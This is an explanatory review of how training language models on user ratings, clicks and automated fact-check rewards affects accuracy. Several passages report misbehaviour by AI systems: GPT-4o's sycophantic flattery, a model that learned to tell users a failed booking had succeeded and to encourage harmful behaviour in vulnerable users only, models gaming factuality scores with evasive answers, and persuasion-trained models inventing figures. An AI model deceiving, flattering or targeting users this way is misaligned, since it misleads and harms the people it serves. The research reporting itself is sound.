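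Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy the thumbs reward caused. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI has not published a test in which it removed only the thumbs reward. The version it restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. The thumbs reward was added in April, so it can't explain the sycophancy in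 the March version, although it may well have made the problem worse.

OpenAI also hasn't published figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors. Flattery can involve false claims. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, at some point that year, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Such cases show that a widely used model would affirm absurdities, but they don't show how often it did so or how much of this behavior came from user ratings.

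In that first statement, OpenAI said it would put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with answers people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover. Someone whose misconception ChatGPT has confirmed may still be satisfied a year later.

### Local user preference optimisation

GPT-4o's training used other user signals besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported on a memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". In *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Low (2025) reposted a longer version of the article that describes an internal method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

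OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of responses millions of times a day, asked which they preferred, and turned their choices into a training signal. One person involved described the process as training a model to copy users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, then using an algorithm to maximise the score. It worked very well commercially, and another person who had worked on the model called the resulting rise in engagement a "wow" bump.

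The Journal's sources also said that early versions of GPT-4o, heavily trained on these signals, improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. When OpenAI put one anonymously on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, it did far better than the company expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

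This testimony comes from unnamed people and includes no published numbers, and a lack of improvement on science tests isn't a loss of accuracy. It does fit Wen and colleagues' finding that, when raters had only a few minutes for each answer, training raised their approval without changing the model's ability. It also suggests that a high place on LM Arena is weak evidence that a model trained on user comparisons has become more reliable, because the site's rankings rely on much the same kind of choice as the training did.

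OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances such feedback with expert review and safety systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That feedback could have been used as a training reward, or it could have led to a change in written instructions or a design decision. Users can also now choose a friendlier style, so one person's preference need not change the default for everyone else.

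### Does a warmer style cause errors?

If user ratings mostly change a model's tone, the change might be harmless, since a cheerful answer can be as accurate as a dry one. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) of the University of Oxford tested whether a warmer tone affects accuracy. Nature published a version of the study in April 2026.

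The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, without user ratings, to train GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to reply more warmly. The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, in which the researchers rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style while keeping its content the same. They then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked its grading.

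In the preprint, training models to be warmer raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the model and task. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The average gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

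The figure in most headlines is harder to interpret because sources report it in different units. The preprint's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, while the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in its announcement of the Nature version, gives 10 to 30 per cent. If a model was wrong 10% of the time, an increase of 10 percentage points would raise its error rate to 20%, while an increase of 10 per cent would raise it to 11%.

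To test whether any extra training might damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model on one test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but this explained little of their extra errors.

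So the warm models were still capable, but they used their knowledge differently in conversation. When asked whether the Apollo landings were real, one replied that opinions differed and that some people had doubts. The reply is literally true, but it fails because it expresses far less confidence than the evidence supports and gives a user who already has doubts no reason to reconsider them.

Together, the Meta and Oxford studies suggest that training on user ratings could make a model less accurate. Training on heart reactions made Meta's model warmer, and training on warm replies made the Oxford models less accurate, but no experiment has tested both steps together. Meta's model was also rewarded for helpfulness, which could have counteracted the effect, and its tone may have changed less than it would have from training only on warm replies. The Oxford models date from 2024, and newer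 models may be able to become warmer with less loss of accuracy. A developer could easily test whether training on user reactions reduces accuracy by asking a model the same factual questions before and after the training, with and without a user who expresses sadness or a mistaken belief.

### Learning which users to mislead

Some users give worse feedback than others, and a model may learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, without needing pairs of answers to compare. After each round of training, the updated model talked to the simulated users again and received new ratings.

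In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway. Lang and colleagues had already analysed almost exactly this case theoretically. Similarly, a user who doesn't open a cited page can't see whether it supports the model's claim.

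In another setting, simulated users talked about problems such as substance abuse. Most of them rated sensible advice highly, but a few gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test on typical users would have found nothing wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little sign of the problem.

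The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having an LLM judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes produced a model that manipulated people more subtly.

The simulation made this easier than it would be in reality. The vulnerable users' background descriptions hinted at their gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and these users gave the wrong rating far more consistently than real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but consider it plausible for small minorities.

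The result raises the possibility that, on factual questions, a model could learn to give careful, well-supported answers to users who check and confident guesses to users who don't. Average accuracy would hide this difference. Williams and colleagues didn't test for it, since their settings involved advice, bookings and political opinions, but the reward would favour this behaviour whenever a model can tell the two groups apart.

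### Reading approval from the next message

Because explicit ratings are rare, some researchers look for approval or disapproval in the user's next message. "No, I meant the other one" is a correction, and "great, now translate it" suggests that the previous answer was acceptable. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a method in which the model itself reads past conversations and labels each user reaction as positive or negative, without human annotators. The prompt states that users often signal approval by moving on to the next stage.

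A user moving on is a reasonable sign of success on tasks where mistakes are obvious. But users also move on after believing a wrong answer to a factual question, so that answer would get the same positive label as a correct one.

The evidence on how well training on user feedback works is mixed, even for goals other than accuracy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether it helped to train on the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the feedback was positive or negative. Adding the content improved performance on the short questions in the MT-Bench benchmark, but not on the longer and more complex ones in WildBench.

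*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several implicit feedback signals, and annotators preferred the replies produced with some of them to the baseline's. Selecting replies that were likely to get any response from the user produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because people also write back when they are provoked or annoyed. A signal that combined joy with length reduced the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

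### What users catch that tests miss

User feedback is still useful because it can reveal failures that developers didn't think to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and users made the problem obvious within about a day of the release. In its post-mortem, OpenAI defended the thumbs signal, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Han and colleagues add that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, which may not reflect what ordinary people need from a chatbot. Across ten earlier models that were not trained directly on hearts, their heart predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each model went on to receive from users.

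Users can also judge some facts well, such as whether the code ran, whether the shop was open or whether a summary of their own report left out the main point. They are worse at judging whether two drugs interact, because they can't check the answer and may never experience the consequences. A thumbs-down on the code therefore comes close to measuring accuracy, while a thumbs-up on the drug answer mostly measures how it sounded. Training on both kinds of rating alike would make a model accurate on questions users can check, but only convincing on the rest. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, but they counted heart reactions rather than errors, so their data can't be used to tell whether this happened.

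This suggests treating complaints as reports to investigate. A developer could collect the answers that got a thumbs-down, have a person or a verifier check them against sources, and base the reward on the result of the check rather than on the rating. This method would still miss errors that no user noticed.

### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Another way to filter ratings is to ask who agrees with whom. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, lets users write short corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly when people who normally disagree both rate it helpful. The core of the scoring is a model that predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

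$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the user is in general. The algorithm learns a scale from past ratings that tends to resemble a political spectrum. The user's position on this scale is $f_u$, and the note's slant is $f_n$. The term $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note once the model has accounted for slant.

Suppose 90% of raters are at +1 on the scale and 10% are at −1. In the first group, 90% approve of note A, but only 10% of the second group do. Note B gets approval from 70% of each group. On a simple count, A wins with 82% to B's 70%. The model instead attributes most of A's support to slant. Ignoring differences in raters' generosity, it gives A a level of 0.5 and B a level of 0.7, so B wins. Both levels include the average $\mu$, which is the same for both notes.

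A developer could train a reward model to predict $i_n$ and use it to train a language model that writes notes. This would reduce the weakness that Williams and colleagues exploited in their political setting, because the model would gain much less from pleasing one side. Many people also rate the same note, and the note appears beside the post it corrects.

The method is harder to apply to ordinary chat. An answer in a private conversation usually has one reader, so a developer would have to show the same answer to different people or predict their reactions. The method also filters out only what shows up as disagreement in the ratings. It would miss flattery, such as calling a user's business plan brilliant, because people on both sides of a political divide like it. A note that repeats a false claim about vitamin C will also score very well if both sides believe the claim.

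## Clicks and time spent as stand-ins for accuracy

Community Notes and thumbs-up buttons depend on people who choose to rate something, and most people don't. But everyone who uses a search engine leaves a record of which links they opened and how long they stayed. Search engines have used these records to improve their rankings for decades. The same method works badly for training models that write cited answers, mainly because users who get a good answer no longer have a reason to click.

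### How search engines learned from clicks

A web search returns a list of links. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search engine logs which results people open, how long they spend on each page and whether they come straight back to the list. If many people skip the first two results and open the third, the ranking model learns to move the third one up. Better rankings attract more users, whose clicks provide more training data. Ranking models also use other signals, such as how well a page matches the query, which pages link to it and how recent it is.

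Raw clicks have an obvious flaw, known as position bias: people mostly look at the top of the list, so a mediocre page in first place can get more clicks than an excellent one in fifth. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring generative search, credits Joachims and colleagues and Dupret and colleagues with the founding models of attention and click bias. In a simple model of this kind, the probability of a click on page $d$ in position $k$ is

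$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\,\rho_d$$

where $\theta_k$ is the chance that a user looks at position $k$ at all, and $\rho_d$ is the chance that someone who looks at the entry for page $d$ clicks on it.

Suppose that 90% of users look at the first search result and 20% look at the fifth. Out of 1,000 searches, the first result gets 270 clicks and the fifth gets 100. Dividing clicks by the number of users who looked gives 270/900, or 30%, for the first result and 100/200, or 50%, for the fifth. The fifth result is more attractive, so the search engine should move it up.

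A search engine can estimate $\theta_k$ by showing the same pages in different positions to a small random share of users. Since the pages are the same, any systematic difference in clicks comes from position. In training, a click at position $k$ then counts for $1/\theta_k$, so clicks far down the list count more.

This correction removes the effect of position but not of an enticing title or excerpt. People click before they read the page, so $\rho_d$ measures how promising the page looks. Time spent on the page is some evidence of its usefulness, but readers can spend as long on a well-written false article as on a true one.

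### One answer in place of a list

A user who clicks on a search result chooses it over the alternatives, but a chatbot usually gives one answer. Dai and colleagues also point out that to produce this answer, the system splits the question into smaller queries, retrieves passages for each, and writes a text based on them. If the user is unhappy, the developer can't tell which of these stages went wrong.

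Few people open the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 American adults who let Pew track their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

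These figures are approximate. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some summaries may have changed by then. It also counted only the first three sources cited in each summary, so it would have missed clicks on any others. On the other hand, when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary.

People search differently when they want a quick fact, which could explain some of the gap between pages with and without summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with controls for the wording of the query and for each person's habits. For queries that were neither questions nor full sentences, the odds of clicking on a result were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. The researchers stress that this is still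 only a correlation. The click rates in this newer paper also date from March 2025.

Rare signals can still be useful in training. Meta trained on heart reactions, which were about ten times rarer than these clicks. The larger problem is interpreting a click on a citation.

### What a click on a citation means

A reader may open a cited page because the subject interests them, because they doubt the answer, or because the answer left something out. If the answer is complete and they already trust its source, they may not click.

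In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer that was either right or wrong. Half of the answers came with three clickable sources, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When the answer had sources but no explanation, people opened at least one source 28.2% of the time if the answer was right and 27.9% of the time if it was wrong. A reward for clicks would therefore have been almost the same for right and wrong answers in this experiment.

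These rates are far higher than Pew's, probably because the participants' task was to find the correct answer. Even so, 189 of the 308 never opened a source. Those who did rated the answer's justification lower, at 4.58 out of 7 compared with 5.08. They may have clicked because the justification looked weak, or lowered their opinion after reading the source. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither suggests that a click indicates approval of the answer.

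When answers had sources but no explanation, participants spent slightly longer on questions with a wrong answer (1.39 minutes on average) than on those with a right one (1.24 minutes). Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants needed more time to resolve conflicts between the answer and its sources. Participants were also more likely to say they would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer (47.1%) than after a right one (34.4%). A developer who rewarded longer conversations in this experiment would have rewarded errors. The experiment covered only 12 questions, chosen because people tend to get them wrong, so the exact differences may not apply elsewhere.

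Short visits are just as hard to interpret. In Pew's data, people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Presumably some stopped because they had found what they needed and others because they had given up.

A reward for clicks can favour a worse answer. In an invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives the limit in days, explains how to cool the rice, and links to a food safety agency's page that says the same. Answer B says that rice is more dangerous than people realise and that the real limit may surprise them, then links to a blog. The developer shows each answer to 1,000 users and gives a reward of 1 whenever someone opens the link. Ten people open A's link and 60 open B's, so A earns 0.01 on average and B earns 0.06. Subtracting the mean of 0.035, as methods such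 as GRPO do, gives A an advantage of −0.025 and B an advantage of +0.025. Training then makes the vague answer with the weaker source more likely.

Correcting for position still leaves B with the higher score. If half the users look at the link under either answer, dividing the click rates by 0.5 gives 0.02 for A and 0.12 for B. Whether people look at a link in a list of results depends largely on its position, but under a generated answer it also depends on whether the answer has already satisfied them. The bias therefore depends partly on the quality that the developer wants to measure.

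Penalising clicks would help A in this case, but it would also favour a confident false answer that nobody thinks to check. An answer with no links would never receive a penalty.

### Training a model to suggest what people click

Clicks work better as a reward when the developer wants a click. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models for the Chinese search company Baidu to suggest what a user might ask next. One model offered three follow-up questions after each answer from Baidu's AI assistant. Another offered ways to refine a writing request, such as "shorter", and a third put a hint in the search box.

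The researchers first trained a small model on 14 days of logs to predict the chance of a click on each suggestion. Telling it where each suggestion appeared improved its predictions, so position bias affects chatbots too. They then scored a whole list by the chance that the user would click on at least one suggestion:

$$r = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted chance of a click on suggestion $k$. A list of three suggestions with a 10% chance each scores $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. The researchers paired high-scoring lists with low-scoring ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO over several rounds.

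When the researchers ran DPO directly on clicked and unclicked lists of follow-up questions, the estimated click rate fell by 0.5%. When they instead chose the pairs by predicted click rate, the estimated rate doubled. A missing click on one list is mostly noise, which the predictor reduces by averaging over many lists.

In a seven-day test with real users, clicks rose by an average of 63% for follow-up questions, 24% for writing options and 42% for search hints. Baidu did not disclose the actual click rates. The predictor had forecast gains of about 120%, 56% and 78% for the strongest version, so only around half the forecast improvement appeared. Min and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the predictor, which had learned from the original model's suggestions and was poor at judging suggestions with much higher click rates.

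The model also learned shortcuts. The predictor gave higher scores to long suggestions, and choosing the highest-scoring lists often produced several that were nearly identical. The researchers used a larger language model to remove near-duplicates and paired lists of similar length. In their measurements, the suggestions became more relevant to the user's query but less varied.

Clicks and time spent do not measure accuracy. This matters less for a suggested question than for an answer, because a suggested question is meant to be clicked. But a question can contain a false assumption. For example, "Why does vitamin C cure colds?" might get many clicks, although vitamin C does not cure colds.

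### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches written from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, using a short biography for each. The readers judged only the messages, so they couldn't check them against the source. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message that most readers chose. In another, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then graded the trained models' messages on new source material.

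The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in the sales pitches, and figures that were not in the source in the speeches and posts. The last column shows how often the model trained with comments beat its untrained version with the simulated audience.

| Model and task | Flagged before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments too | Win rate with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
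| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 50.5% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 53.0% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | 52.4% |

The number of flagged posts rose most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Llama's posts, by contrast, contained fewer invented figures after training, even though they won more often.

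Some of the headline results are weaker than they sound. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the untrained Llama's pitches three times and flagged between 1.76% and 2.54%, a wider range than the reported rise. The abstract pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the detailed results show that the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The election figures in the abstract come from different models.

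The disinformation test flags any figure missing from the source, even a correct one, and misses false claims that contain no numbers. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's grading against human labels, but on only 20 examples for each test.

A second simulated audience gave less consistent results. El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, and repeated the training. The models' average win rates rose about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation in sales still increased by 18% on average, but invented figures in election speeches did not change on average. In social media posts, invented figures rose by 77% for Qwen trained with comments and fell in the other three cases. The models could therefore often win over this audience without inventing more figures. Populist language in the speeches became more frequent on average with both audiences.

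The simulated people are also rather odd. The first audience's biographies came from a dataset of characters, and the paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 real people. Across 49 pairs of descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This supports the claim that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, although the statistical test treated repeated choices by the same participant as independent. Participants were not asked to spot false statements, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish invented claims.

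El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides related evidence from language models that bargain with each other. Training either the buyer or the seller to get a better deal for itself made that side less honest, even though the reward had no term for deception and the training kept the model close to its starting point. Unlike in El and Zou's experiment, the reward was profit rather than approval, and the dishonesty appeared in the offers rather than the wording.

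These experiments show that rewarding an outcome such as a sale or a click can have unwanted effects on what a model writes, including more invented figures in some settings. They don't show that rewarding clicks on citations makes answers less accurate. That harm is an inference from Kim and colleagues' finding that people opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers. None of the accounts of training at Baidu, Meta and OpenAI discussed so far describes a reward for clicks on citations, but this is weak evidence about what the companies do, because companies publish little about their rewards.

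### Asking for feedback on each stage

Dai and colleagues propose collecting feedback on each stage of a search rather than only on the final answer. In their "User Debug Mode", a user could edit the smaller queries, rate the retrieved documents and correct a draft of the answer. If someone asking about vitamin C rejected a runners' forum as a source, the developer would know that the error came from the retrieval stage. The system could use this feedback immediately to rewrite part of the answer, and later to retrain the stage that failed.

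Most people won't do this work, so the proposal also includes a "Shadow User Mode", in which a personal software agent learns a user's preferences and gives feedback for them. A "Feedback Store" would let people share their corrections and perhaps earn money from them.

*NExT-Search* proposes a system but does not test it. Feedback on individual documents would restore much of the detail that search engines got from clicks, and it would be less ambiguous than clicks because rejecting a source is a clear judgement. But it would still depend on what the user knows. Someone who trusts the runners' forum would approve it as a source, and an agent trained on that person's past choices would probably do the same.

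Developers can also get clearer feedback from what people write. In *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, a survey of generative search, Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) note that people now routinely tell these systems in words what they want. A user who writes "your source doesn't say that" has given the developer a specific claim to check. The survey also counts software agents among a system's users. If an agent opens every cited page automatically, its clicks don't show whether a person was interested or doubtful.

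Clicks could still help developers decide which ratings to trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the prepared answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so this gap may partly reflect how careful they were. A developer could give more weight to ratings from people who opened the cited page, without rewarding the click itself. But most participants who opened a source still answered incorrectly, so even these ratings can't replace checking the claims.

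## Rewards from checking each claim against evidence

Software can check far more claims than a reader would. It can split a long answer into dozens of statements, search for evidence on each one and count how many the evidence supports, and it can repeat this for every answer a model writes in training. Researchers first built these checks to evaluate models and later used them as rewards. Training with these rewards reduces false claims, but models have also learned to raise their scores by making fewer claims or by adding true but irrelevant ones.

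### From an answer to a score

An answer about Marie Curie might say, "Born in Warsaw in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes and discovered uranium." A language model first splits this sentence into atomic claims, each stating one thing: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and she discovered uranium. A search tool retrieves passages for each claim, and a second model, the verifier, decides whether the passages support it. The verifier should accept the first three claims and reject the last, since Curie discovered polonium and radium. The software then combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is factual precision, the fraction of claims that are supported, which is 3/4 here.

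*FActScore* (Sewon Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set this pattern by checking the claims in short biographies against Wikipedia. It scored claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals, and ChatGPT's was 58%. Checking one answer by hand cost about $4, while an automatic version estimated a model's score with an error below 2%.

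The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies mostly fit these assumptions, but medical answers fit them badly, because an error in a drug's dose would count no more than an error in the year it was approved.

Even for biographies, Wikipedia was sometimes unreliable for checking claims. One answer said that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but his own page doesn't mention it, so an annotator marked the claim as unsupported. Another answer credited a film producer with several awards for his first film as a director. Wikipedia's text included the same claim, but a table on the site listed only one award, and the news article cited in the text didn't support the claim. A verifier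 that had retrieved only the text would have accepted the false claim.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) used Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted too many claims. From one text it produced four overlapping claims about one museum, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", and from another the claim that 3.2 is a number. Their own measure, VeriScore, extracts only specific claims about events or states, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It then uses each claim as a search query and gives the verifier the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aimed to speed up such checks, built on VeriScore because it suits more kinds of text.

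Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against the search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 3%. They were inconclusive for the other 42%, either because the claim was too vague or because no result addressed some part of it. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, along with the contradicted ones. So when VeriScore serves as a reward, it mostly penalises claims for which the search results are inconclusive. Some of these claims will be made up, but others will be true and hard to find evidence for.

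### Why precision alone favours short answers

Suppose a model writes three answers to a question about a scientist. The first gives only two safe facts, the second is a normal answer, and the third is long and careless.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | $F_1$ with $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe facts | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

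If precision is the reward, the average reward is 0.82. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which gives advantages of +0.18, −0.02 and −0.17. Training therefore makes the answer with two safe facts more likely, although the normal answer contains four times as much true information. An evasive answer such as "she was a scientist who made important discoveries" does just as well, because it is easy to support.

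The last column shows the correction that SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted. With $S$ supported claims, precision $P$ and recall $R$, the score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in models' answers for that type of task. The advantages become −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15, so training would now move away from the two safe facts. But $K$ is only a count. Ten trivial facts satisfy it as well as ten important ones.

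The first attempts to train on such measures ran into the problem with precision. Many reduced false claims but also made answers shorter and less detailed. According to Chen and colleagues at Meta, Tian and colleagues (2023) and the FLAME project (2024) used automatic fact checks such as FActScore to decide which of two answers was better, then trained on the pairs with DPO. This training was offline, meaning that the researchers collected and scored the answers once, in advance, so it didn't matter much that the checks were slow.

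### Adding detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues wanted to score new answers throughout training, but the original VeriScore software was too slow, taking about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 high-end graphics processors.

Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, is

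$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,J$$

The first term is nearly the precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. In the third, $J$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to discourage answers that are true but irrelevant.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers when precision is equal. One supported claim scores 1/2, while fifty score 50/51. In the example above, the three answers would score 0.67, 0.73 and 0.62, so the normal answer would score highest even without the other two terms. This may be why the run rewarded for precision alone didn't lose detail.

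The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
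| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The run rewarded for precision and detail has the best precision and the worst win rate. Its answers included more correct but general statements that had little to do with the question, much like the early answer about Leon Wildes. Adding the relevance term lowered precision a little but made the answers better than the original model's. Chen and colleagues left the detail term out of the reward for their main model.

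They also trained a version with DPO on answers scored in advance. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. They paired answers of similar length so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. But they chose the pairs by precision, without scoring relevance, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring answers as the model generates them.

The researchers used VeriScore for both the reward and the final measurement, although with different models inside it, and did no human checking. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts. In biographies, 53% of the trained model's claims were still unsupported, down from 74% before training.

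### One contradiction and the answer scores zero

Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped partial credit. Their reward, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward or Binary RAR, is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, the researchers searched the web for each prompt and saved up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the whole answer at once. Because this method doesn't split the answer into claims, it checks two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

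In theory, this reward should favour short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1. The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts this pressure. In one test, the model collapsed into brief, uninformative answers with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but kept its detail at 0.003. However, the researchers' larger model did not collapse at 0.001, so the safe value seems to vary between models.

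The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B. The second column averages results over two sets of long answers. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge rates how well a model responds to ordinary requests. The last column averages ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, including AlpacaEval.

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
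| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding overall quality made the model slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

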